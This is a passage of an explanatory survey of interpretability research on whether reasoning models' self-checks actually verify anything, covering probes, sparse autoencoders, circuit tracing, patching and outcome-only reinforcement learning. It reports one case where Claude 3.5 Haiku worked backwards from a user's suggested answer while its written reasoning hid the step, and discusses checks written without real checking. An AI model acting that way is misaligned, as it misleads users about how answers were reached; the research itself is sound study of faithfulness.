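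Models may still use the information despite these failures. Adding a fixed direction is a crude intervention that could fail if the network uses the signal only in combination with others. Steering was also easier with the TrueThinking direction, which only had to change whether the model used text that was already there, whereas the directions in Jia and Mu's experiment had to change how the model responded to an error.

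### Features found without labels

The difference of means can find only behaviours that someone has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains without labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. This limit tends to make each feature represent a pattern that recurs in the data. Researchers then name a feature by looking at where it is active.

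In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the steps of a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. To interpret the features, they then had GPT-5 label steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and identified the features most active for each label. They averaged the reflection features into one direction and used it to steer the model. On AIME 2025, the number of reflective steps was 90.5 without steering, 58.6 with the strongest suppression and 166.9 with the strongest amplification.

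In their worked example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It writes two reflective steps when the researchers suppress reflection, four when they don't steer it, and six when they amplify it. It reaches the correct answer, (3, π/2), every time, so the extra checks only confirm it.

The steering's effect was also limited because the researchers applied it to the final layer's activations, at the last token of each step. No later layer could process the change, so it directly affected only the next token, which is the first token of the next step. The steering therefore made the model more or less likely to begin a step with a word such as "Wait". The model could still perform a real check as it continued from that word, but the check would come from the whole network's later computation rather than from the steering direction.

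The same autoencoder also provided a direction that makes the model more certain of its next token. Steering along this direction reduced reflective steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and accuracy from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. Most of the lost reflection evidently had little effect on the score, although a test this small could miss a modest benefit.

### Features that respond to characteristic words

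*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supposed reasoning features respond to reasoning or to the words typically used in it. Using six models, the researchers followed a common method and selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning.

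Depending on the model, layer and traces, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, including those with small effects. In the main results, 23 to 66 out of 100 features had a large effect.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting. To test this, it wrote text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and it also paraphrased reasoning traces. Every feature failed the test because it activated on the text without reasoning and barely activated on the paraphrased reasoning. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down".

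They also give a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour words. A common sparsity penalty sets any component below a threshold to zero. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a component of size 1 in a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning, which varies from trace to trace, also has a total size of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions. Each of those 100 components then has a size of 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the autoencoder keeps the component for the word and sets the other 100 to zero.

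The experiment doesn't settle whether models have internal signals for checking. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning text with web text rather than checks with other reasoning steps, and only one of their six models had been trained on reasoning traces. They also tested features one at a time, so they could not rule out a signal spread over many features. Their criteria were strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. But the experiment does show that a feature's association with reasoning text, which earlier studies often used to name it, is not enough to establish what the feature represents.

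### Voiced doubt and repeated calculation

Labels that depend on a passage's role instead of its wording make it easier to separate the two. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used such labels to study mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them (8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B).

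GPT-5.5 read whole traces and gave each sentence or clause one of six labels, including planning, execution and reflection. The codebook discouraged labelling a passage "reflection" based only on its opening words. As a result, 29% of the reflection passages contained no marker of doubt, and 13% of the execution passages did contain one.

Probes could predict these labels from the router's scores, with an F1 of 0.709 on whole passages, compared with 0.566 for a classifier that used only the words. In a separate test, leaving out the first five tokens of each passage lowered the probe's score only from 0.693 to 0.677. Opening words such as "wait" therefore explain little of the result, although later words could still have helped.

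The researchers then prevented the router from choosing the experts most associated with a given label. On 100 MATH-500 problems, suppressing the reflection experts made traces 5% longer, while suppressing the planning experts made them 22% shorter. The table shows what happened on one problem, where the model has to count the ways to choose 4 of 5 upper-class soldiers and 8 of 10 lower-class ones.

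| Experts suppressed | Reflection sentences | Planning sentences | Rounds of rechecking after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Reflection | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Planning | 3 | 7 | 2 |

When the researchers suppressed the reflection experts, the model expressed less doubt but rechecked its answer just as often. The table describes only one response per condition, and the researchers suppressed twice as many planning experts as reflection experts, but they report the same pattern in averages over 100 problems.

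The codebook helps explain the pattern. Rechecking often begins with a plan, such as "let me compute it directly", and continues with a calculation, so much of it isn't labelled as reflection. In Bogdan and colleagues' base-16 example, too, the sentence that began the successful check was labelled as planning. Steering based on the label "reflection" may therefore act mainly on expressions of doubt and leave the recalculation in place.

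Wang and colleagues also chose sets of experts to suppress for four models on four benchmarks, and every set included planning experts. Suppressing these sets shortened output by a median of 30.4% and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppressing random sets of the same size lengthened output in 14 of the 16 cases. In one trace where suppression lasted only 100 tokens, the model began the postponed check as soon as the suppression ended.

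Most of the checks that disappeared came after the model had given an answer, which on MATH-500 was usually correct, so the steady accuracy doesn't show that those checks did no real checking. The study also used one judge for all its labels and reports no comparison with human labellers, and it notes that the line between planning and reflection is often unclear.

### Controls that separate wording from checking

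Researchers can use a direction inside the network to make a model write text that looks like checking, such as "let me check". This does not show that the model is computing a comparison, because the same steering could produce a careful recalculation or an empty reassurance. Three controls can help determine whether an internal signal depends on the wording. The table applies them to the product 17 × 24.

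| Control | Example | Signal for wording | Signal for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a check | "Let me check: 340 + 68 = 408" becomes "Going over that sum, 340 and 68 make 408" | Weakens or disappears | Stays |
| Put the cue word in unrelated text | "The passengers wait for the train" | Appears | Stays absent |
| Use a check without a marker | "340 + 68 is 408, not 398" | Stays absent | Appears |

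Ma and colleagues applied the first two controls to reasoning features in general. The third requires labels that don't depend on keywords, such as those on the reflection passages without markers of doubt in *Routes of Reasoning*. This control matters because models still reflect when researchers block the usual words.

A signal could pass all three controls and still indicate only that the model is writing a check. A signal that tracks the comparison itself would also have to differ between a check of 408 and an otherwise identical check of 406. Similarly, a steering direction that improves checking should raise the catch rate by more than the false-alarm rate.

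## Tracing a check and its result through the network

A probe or a steering direction can show that a model holds some information while it writes a check, but not how it reaches its verdict. Researchers study that by looking for the circuit behind the verdict, the components that carry information from the number being checked to the word that accepts or rejects it. They then disable or replace those components and see whether the verdict changes. The clearest account so far is of a small model trained on a number game.

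### A check in the Countdown game

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to play Countdown, in which the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used reinforcement learning, following the recipe for R1-Zero. The training made the model's traces almost uniform, so a simple program could find every check. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, for example, the model made five attempts.

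| Attempt | Total the model wrote | Verdict the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

Each verdict comes in brackets after the total, so the model produces either "this" or "not" at a known point. Lee and colleagues examined the activations there.

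Since the prompt contains the target, the researchers expected the model to check an attempt by attending to the target. Each layer's attention is split into separate units called heads. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least 10% of their attention on the target when an attempt was right. All but one are in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers. These heads belong to a known type that attends to earlier occurrences of the current token, so when the model writes a total of 28, they attend to the 28 in the prompt.

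The second half of the network contains units that make words expressing a verdict more likely. When one of these units is active, it adds a fixed vector to the activations. Lee and colleagues found the units by training a probe at each layer to separate right attempts from wrong ones, then picking the units whose vectors were most similar to the probe's directions. Some of the "success" units promote words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly". The "failure" units often promote Chinese words with meanings such as "failed" or "not enough".

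To test whether the model needs these parts, the researchers turned them off in 300 cases where it had found a right solution and accepted it. Turning off the success units lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to somewhere between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but it usually remained the model's first choice. Turning off all 33 heads made the model reject almost every right solution. Lee and colleagues then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success units. Removing three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to produce the same effect. The activations of most success units fell to near zero or below, and the model kept trying new combinations indefinitely.

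This check meets both conditions for genuine verification. Its verdict depends on whether the written total matches the target, and the verdict determines whether the model stops or tries again. With the three heads removed, the check no longer meets the first condition. The false-alarm rate rises to nearly 1, and the catch rate presumably stays high, because the model's predictions look as they normally do after a wrong attempt. In a few examples, adding the probe's "solved" direction to the activations pushed the verdict toward success instead. With a target of 46, the model then wrote a total of 52 followed by "Yes, we got it!"

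Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the three heads are not the whole circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets, of up to 17 heads, that also disabled the check. One head in layer 17 appears in every set they list.

### The same heads before training, and in a larger model

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B as it was before Countdown training, giving it five worked examples in the same format. Turning off the 33 heads again disabled the check in nearly all cases, counting those where the model first rejected a correct solution and then accepted it. Turning off the three heads had a weaker effect than in the trained model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. Training may not always work this way, since *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports heads that hardly matter in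 a base model but become critical after training on mathematics.

The researchers did not narrow the set of heads as far in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Because the worked examples made the prompt longer, they lowered the attention threshold to 5%, and 552 of the model's 1,920 heads met it. A subset of 351 heads was more effective than the full 552, but it is still 18% of the model's heads, compared with 0.5% for the three heads in the small model.

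Even then, the larger model usually recovered. It would mark a correct solution as wrong and then write, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of a larger verification circuit. Here "wait" also introduces a correction that changes the outcome, although the experiment doesn't show which components produced the correction.

### Why a target in the prompt makes checking easy

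To check a result in Countdown, the model only has to compare two numbers already in the text. Checking that 17 × 24 is 408 is harder because the prompt doesn't contain 408, so the model has to supply the correct product itself. Lee and colleagues call the first kind of check context-based verification and the second prior-based verification, and they studied only the first.

Their own examples show how little the Countdown check covers. In the first attempt in the table, the model took 40 − 14 to be 10 instead of 26. The total should have been 6, so "not 28" was the right verdict anyway. In another trace, the numbers were 3, 87 and 38 and the target was 46. The model's first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, equals 46, but the model miscalculated the total as 113 and rejected a correct solution. The check worked, since 113 is not 46, but it could not catch the arithmetic mistake.

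Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how models check a solution when the prompt gives no correct number to compare with. They showed four small chat models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether they were valid. They found "consistency heads", which respond to whether the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. A model that relies on these heads should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models had great difficulty with these cases, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly classified only about 12% of the pairs of right and wrong solutions.

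To confirm that the heads were responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. They ran the model on a solution with a mismatch, saved the output of six consistency heads, and inserted it while the model read a solution with the same error in both places. The model then detected many more of the errors. As a control, they also patched six randomly chosen heads.

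The models could all work out the right sum when asked, but they did so too late in the network. A probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had made the comparison. Copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1 improved its accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81%.

A written check could achieve the same thing without changing the model's internals. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" before giving its verdict, the sum computed in its late layers becomes a token that its early layers can compare with 16. "Let me check. Yes, that's right" gives the early layers no new sum to compare. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked only for an immediate verdict, so they did not test this, but the mechanism is a reason to expect checks with written working to catch errors that terse ones miss.

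Larger models can also judge an answer without a target in the prompt or any written working. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B factual questions, then showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. They then erased the information about the answer from the model's input, which almost completely removed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at just the line break after the answer brought back about 74% of that ability.

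A probe could still predict the verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect. The network contained the information at those positions without using it for the verdict. Disabling the line break alone did not impair checking, because the last token of the answer carried the same signal. An experimenter who ran only this test might have wrongly concluded that the line break played no part in checking.

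### Patching a written step with a known target answer

Many patching experiments measure only whether the model's output gets better or worse. Yuan and colleagues, whose probe separated right traces from wrong ones, also patched activations from a right trace into a wrong one on the same problem. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that the error signal reflects the quality of the computation without controlling it. But accuracy could also have fallen because replacing a whole internal state disrupted the calculation.

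A more specific prediction avoids much of this ambiguity. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed patches that should each produce one particular wrong answer. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names, so the model can't know the answers from its training. In a made-up example of this form, the prompt gives three facts: the guide of Palt is Grunkum, the owner of Grunkum is Vesk, and the owner of Tirrel is Mosh. Asked for the owner of Palt's guide, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and then answers Vesk.

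The experiment on this problem would go as follows:

1. Change the prompt so that the guide of Palt is Tirrel, run the model, and save its activations where it writes "Tirrel".
2. Return to the original prompt and let the model write "Grunkum", but replace its activations at that name with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue. If it uses what it stated in step 1, it should now answer Mosh.

The text still contains "Grunkum", so the model can't get "Mosh" by rereading it. A patch that only disrupted the model would rarely produce that exact name. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B at the eighth of its 36 layers, or across the tested layers where the paper gives a range.

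| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | Answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases |
| Edit the name in the text | Changed to the predicted one in 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model reason again | Changed to the predicted one in 83% |
| Insert the same activations at a random position | Changed to the predicted one in 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | Never changed |
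| Patch in a name from a different problem | Changed to that name in 1% to 15% |

The patches lost their effect by layer 20. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that the model reads a stated step in its early and middle layers, so changes in later layers come too late.

They also conclude that text editing, the usual way to test whether a step matters, overstates how much models use their written steps. On matched cases, text editing changed the answer more often than patching did, by 11.4 percentage points. Only text editing changed the answer in 111 cases, and only patching did in 14. The gap was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for those with two lookups compared with 6.6 for those with six.

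The limits of patching probably explain part of this gap. Even patching the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, less often than editing the text did. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original name intact in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it, and it cuts names short when their lengths differ. So the 76.9% could be too low, just as the 88.2% could be too high.

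The smaller Qwen3-1.7B got 120 of the 250 problems right in the required format, compared with 224 for Qwen3-4B. Patching changed its answer to the predicted one in 54.8% of cases and text editing in 67.6%. Its patching rate fell from 68.4% on two-lookup problems to 29.7% on six-lookup ones, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers say the small model's stated reasoning becomes decorative on harder problems. But its text-editing rate also fell by at least 28 points. The small model may often have failed to complete the remaining lookups correctly from the new name, which it must do to give the predicted answer.

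*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used a similar design on models that count items by listing them. The researchers took the activations from, for example, the fourth city in a list and inserted them at the third. If those activations record the model's position in the list, the model should skip a city and write the fifth one next. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with a Qwen model and 21 of 30 with a Gemma model, compared with none and two when the researchers inserted the model's own activations for the current item.

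### What patching a check would require

A lookup step supplies a name that the next step needs, so these results don't show whether models use their checks. The design is harder to apply to a check, which has only two possible verdicts. If a patch changes "yes" to "no", the model may have detected an error, or the patch may have disrupted the model so that it answers "no" to every check.

Patching in both directions would help separate these possibilities. An experimenter could prepare two traces that are identical except that one claims 17 × 24 is 408 and the other claims 406, and stop each just before the check. Inserting the activations for 406 into the first trace should make the model reject the answer, and inserting those for 408 into the second should make it accept the answer. If patching merely disrupted the model, both verdicts would be more likely to shift the same way. The evidence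 would be especially convincing if the model explicitly rejected 406 while the text still read 408.

The model would have to write the check after the patch, since a check written for the original number may already contain the verdict on that number. A second patch, at the verdict, could test whether the model acts on it. If it does, inserting activations from a rejection should make the model abandon the result or recalculate it, even though the text reads "that's right". As a control, the experimenter could insert activations from another approval of the same number, which should change nothing.

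### Following a calculation from feature to feature

Patching tests a route through the network that researchers already suspect, and circuit tracing can help them find one. The method, described in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of a model with a more readable approximation made of features, then graphs which features activate which others on a given prompt. Researchers test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

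One of the two best-known cases is Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model said it had carried the one, but the graph showed parallel paths for the rough size and the last digit. The researchers found the same last-digit feature, which responds to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, it helped the model work out the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped it for a feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. As in the lookup experiment, they knew what output to expect from the intervention, and the model produced it.

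In the other case, the cosine problem, Anthropic found that the model worked backwards from a user's suggested answer. The suggestion was 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Suppressing the features for the 4, for the 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's output away from 0.8. The graph shows the division, which the model's text leaves out. Without the graph, a reader could suspect the backward calculation only by trying different suggestions.

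These graphs show what information attention moved but not why a head attended to one place rather than another, which is a particular weakness when studying checks. In the cosine case, they don't explain why the model used the suggestion at all. In Countdown, the central part of the check is attending to the matching number in the prompt, and the graph could leave that out.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applied a related method to the word "wait". Its graphs included only what reasoning training had changed in the model. They looked similar in several settings, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model. The graphs can help explain why a model writes "wait", but whether it then checks anything depends on the text and computation that follow.

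### Whether reasoning and direct answers rely on the same features

Researchers can also compare a model's internal state after reasoning with its state when it answers at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with five models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They had each model answer with and without reasoning, and kept the questions where the two answers agreed. A sparse autoencoder then listed the features active at the moment of answering in each case. To see whether the shared features mattered, the researchers removed them from the direct run and measured

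drop = P(answer | activations intact) − P(answer | shared features removed).

Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen other features, which had almost no effect. Removing the same number of the most active features lowered it only slightly more. The shared features and the most active features may largely overlap, so the shared features could matter partly because they are highly active.

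The similarity between the two runs barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. Removing those features caused a drop above the median in 54% of the highly similar cases, compared with the 50% expected if similarity and effect were unrelated. Wang and colleagues also found that some features with large effects corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning. In a question about Chinese folk art, for example, the active features included one for names transliterated from Chinese and another for the style of examination questions.

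This experiment covers only questions that the model answered the same way without a trace, and only the moment of answering, so it doesn't test whether the model used its trace. But it is a useful warning for studies of checks. If a model's activations during "let me check" resemble those from a real recalculation, that alone is weak evidence that the model is recalculating or that the result will affect its answer.

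### How far circuit evidence reaches

Planted errors can show that a check catches some mistakes and misses others. Circuit evidence can explain why and predict untested failures. Bertolazzi and colleagues found heads that match digits, predicted that the models would miss errors when the same wrong number appeared in both places, and confirmed it. Their strongest model got about 99% of mismatched cases right, so testing only those would have suggested that it could check addition. Circuit evidence can also reveal a comparison that the model never writes down, or show that two identically worded checks work differently.

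So far, this kind of evidence comes mainly from small models or short prompts. The Countdown circuit was found in a model trained on one game, and it was much more diffuse in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Kumaran and colleagues studied a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, but deliberately chose factual questions with no reasoning trace. They suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but this has not been tested.

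Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to circuit tracing in models of moderate size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that drawing an attribution graph, the kind of graph circuit tracing produces, takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses these graphs to flag wrong steps in logic, arithmetic and GSM8K problems, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds them for whole sentences of reasoning. Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model.

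Explaining a model's behaviour with a graph is still difficult when the task involves real mathematics. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tried to explain why models had preferred a wrong token to a right one on four benchmarks. On three of them, including tests of coding and instruction-following, identifying which parts of the input had influenced the choice was usually enough to explain it. On MATH, a substantial share of the errors remained unexplained even with a graph of the model's internal states. The paper attributes this to the graphs being too coarse for numerical mistakes, which may require tracing individual neurons.

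## Why training can produce checks that are not used

Tracing a circuit can show that a check's verdict has no effect, but not why a model would write such a check. Reasoning models do this partly because developers train them largely with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The training then makes the tokens in the successful responses more likely and those in the others less likely. In a simplified form of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, every token in a response gets the same push:

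push = reward for this response − average reward for all responses to the problem.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that R1-Zero's training treated a faulty trace that happened to reach the right answer exactly like a correct trace.

Suppose a model writes two responses to the earlier pencil problem, which asks for the total in 17 boxes of 24 plus 6 loose pencils:

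- Response A works out 17 × 24 = 408, adds "Let me check. Yes, that's right", and answers 414.
- Response B works out 17 × 24 = 398, doesn't check it, and answers 404.

The average reward is 0.5, so every token in response A gets a push of +0.5. This includes the tokens in the check, even though the result was already right and the model may not have compared anything. If response A had first reached 398 and then corrected it by recalculating, the check would have received the same +0.5.

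Training treats useful and idle checks differently only over many responses. An idle check doesn't change how often the model succeeds, so on average the reward neither encourages nor discourages it, unless training also penalizes length. With only a few responses per problem, chance can make an idle check more common.

A genuine check raises the success rate only if there are errors to correct. The check in the table is assumed to correct half of all wrong results and make 1% of right results wrong.

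| Results wrong before the check | Success with an idle check | Success with the genuine check | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 79.4% | 19.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 94.1% | 4.1 |
| 2% | 98% | 98.02% | 0.02 |

As the model improves, checking properly earns it almost no extra reward. If every response to a problem is right, every update from that problem is zero, so training on it has no effect on the checks. A model could therefore learn to check its work on hard problems, then repeat the wording on easy ones without any training pressure to make the comparison it describes.

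### Checking habits before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it in some successful responses. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied where checking habits come from and whether they help a model learn. They used the same method to train two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%.

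GPT-4o-mini labelled four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the small one but still backtracked little.

This agrees with earlier reports of self-reflection at the start of training, and with the finding that a base model already has a direction associated with backtracking. But base models differ. OLMo-3, for example, hardly ever wrote "wait" after pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there.

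A model could also learn from pretraining to write that it has checked something without checking it. When people write "I checked this and it's right", they have often done the checking elsewhere, so the text contains only their conclusion. A model that learns to predict such text can learn when these conclusions usually appear without learning how to do the checking.

To test whether the habits caused Qwen's advantage, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen had when the traces included backtracking. It reached only 30% to 35% when they were replaced with placeholder tokens of the same length, so extra length alone did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical text rich in the four behaviours also brought Llama level with Qwen, but similar text in which they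 were rare did not.

Llama did just as well after fine-tuning on traces that showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers as it did after fine-tuning on traces with correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct solutions. But a trace with a wrong answer can still contain real checks. In Countdown, a model can correctly reject ten combinations because their totals miss the target, and still fail to find a solution. The experiment did not include traces with random verdicts, which would better test whether the wording of checks is enough on its own.

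In the version of Llama that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. This makes sense for a game in which most attempts fail, because a player has to compare the total with the target to know when to stop.

Late in its training, Qwen also wrote fewer explicit verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Instead, it just tried one combination after another until it reached the target. To stop at the right one, it presumably still compared each total with the target without writing the comparison down.

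### Training on more reflection, or on more corrections

Reflection in training data can also help a model without making it better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They built six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting traces after the first candidate answer for one set, after the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth, then having the model that wrote each trace finish the response. Traces with more reflection are longer, so the set cut after the sixth candidate covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the set cut after the first.

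They then fine-tuned two chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these sets. On average across the two models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the set with the most reflection than after training on the set with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace.

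Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text showed the models a wider range of approaches to each problem. It seems less likely that the text improved their first answers by teaching them to check intermediate results, because the text before the first answer did not get longer.

The small gain from corrections is unsurprising because the traces mostly repeated right answers and so contained few corrections to learn from. Kang and colleagues therefore built five more training sets from about 6,000 problems, varying the share of traces in which the model corrected a wrong candidate answer.

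| Share of traces with a correction | Llama: wrong candidates followed by a right one | Qwen: wrong candidates followed by a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Even when every trace contained a successful correction, the models did not learn to correct more of their own wrong answers. One reason may be that fine-tuning on such a trace also trains the model to write the original mistake. The model can learn to write a wrong answer, then "wait", then a right answer, without learning to recognize when an answer is wrong.

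Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. But better first answers leave fewer errors to correct, so these small increases could hide some improvement in the share of errors the models corrected.

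These results distinguish the value of reflection as training data from its value when a model solves a problem. Training on repeated derivations can make a model more accurate even if the similar passages it then writes hardly affect its answers.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

*Beyond Semantics* tests a more extreme case, in which the traces have nothing to do with the problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each trace records the exploration precisely, listing the cells in the order the algorithm visited them, including dead ends. A program can check every step, which is not possible with ordinary prose.

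The researchers trained some models on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with its correct path but a different maze's trace. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning, in percent, on new mazes of the type each model had trained on. A trace counts as valid only if all its steps are legal and lead to the path the model gives.

| Mazes and training traces | Right paths, before | Right paths, after | Valid traces among right paths, before | Valid traces among right paths, after |
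|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, matching traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| No loops, shuffled traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, matching traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, shuffled traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

On the mazes without loops, a model trained only on paths, without traces, got just 10% right. Writing an irrelevant trace was therefore far better than writing none, and on both types of maze it was better than writing a relevant one. Since the shuffled traces carry no information about the maze being solved, the model must solve it in its activations. The extra tokens may allow more computation, as strings of dots can, or predicting the traces may have taught the model something general about mazes.

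The last two columns show how reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between a trace and an answer. On the mazes with random walls, accuracy rose by 33 points while the share of valid traces fell by almost half. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not penalize invalid traces. But on mazes without loops, the traces stayed almost entirely valid.

The validity figures may also understate how closely the traces are connected to the answers, because a single illegal step makes a trace of several thousand tokens invalid, even if the model used all the rest. Valmeekam and colleagues did not edit the traces to see whether the paths changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models trained on matching traces relied on them.

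In a further test, the researchers shuffled only some of the traces. Accuracy fell when a small share was shuffled, then rose as the share grew, until it matched or exceeded its original level. They conclude that the consistency of the traces matters, not their meaning. A model that learns from mostly correct traces may come to rely on their content, so a few irrelevant ones would lower its accuracy. If almost all the traces are irrelevant, the model can learn to ignore their content.

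### The case against reading traces as thought

In a position paper reported on by The Decoder, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the maze study, and his colleagues conclude from such results that treating intermediate tokens as human-like reasoning is a kind of "cargo cult" thinking. They compare reading a trace to interpreting a Rorschach inkblot, where people find meanings they have supplied themselves. They see words such as "aha" as likely continuations of the text, not signs of insight. They recommend judging intermediate tokens only by whether they improve the answer, even if the tokens make no sense to a reader.

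The maze results support part of this argument. They show that traces can improve accuracy even when they have no meaning for the problem, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence that a trace describes the computation. But they don't show that models fail to use meaningful traces. In the lookup experiment described earlier, changing the activations at one stated name often changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the name that followed from the change.

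Small models trained only on mazes may also be a poor guide to large language models. A maze model learns its 944 tokens from scratch, and the only traces it trains on are shuffled. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text what usually follows "17 × 20 = 340", and it would have to unlearn this to ignore what it writes. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and found largely consistent results, which weakens this objection, although the task was still finding paths through mazes.

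What a model learns from traces also seems to depend on its ability. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on long Countdown traces and tested them on other tasks. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 41.7% for Qwen3-14B and from 12.0% to 26.0% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 1.7% to 2.3% for InternLM2.5-20B, which was the weakest of the three at mathematics before the training. Countdown needs only basic arithmetic, so the traces can't have taught the Qwen models competition mathematics. Ren and colleagues conclude that strong models learn transferable procedures such as backtracking, while weak ones imitate the length of the traces.

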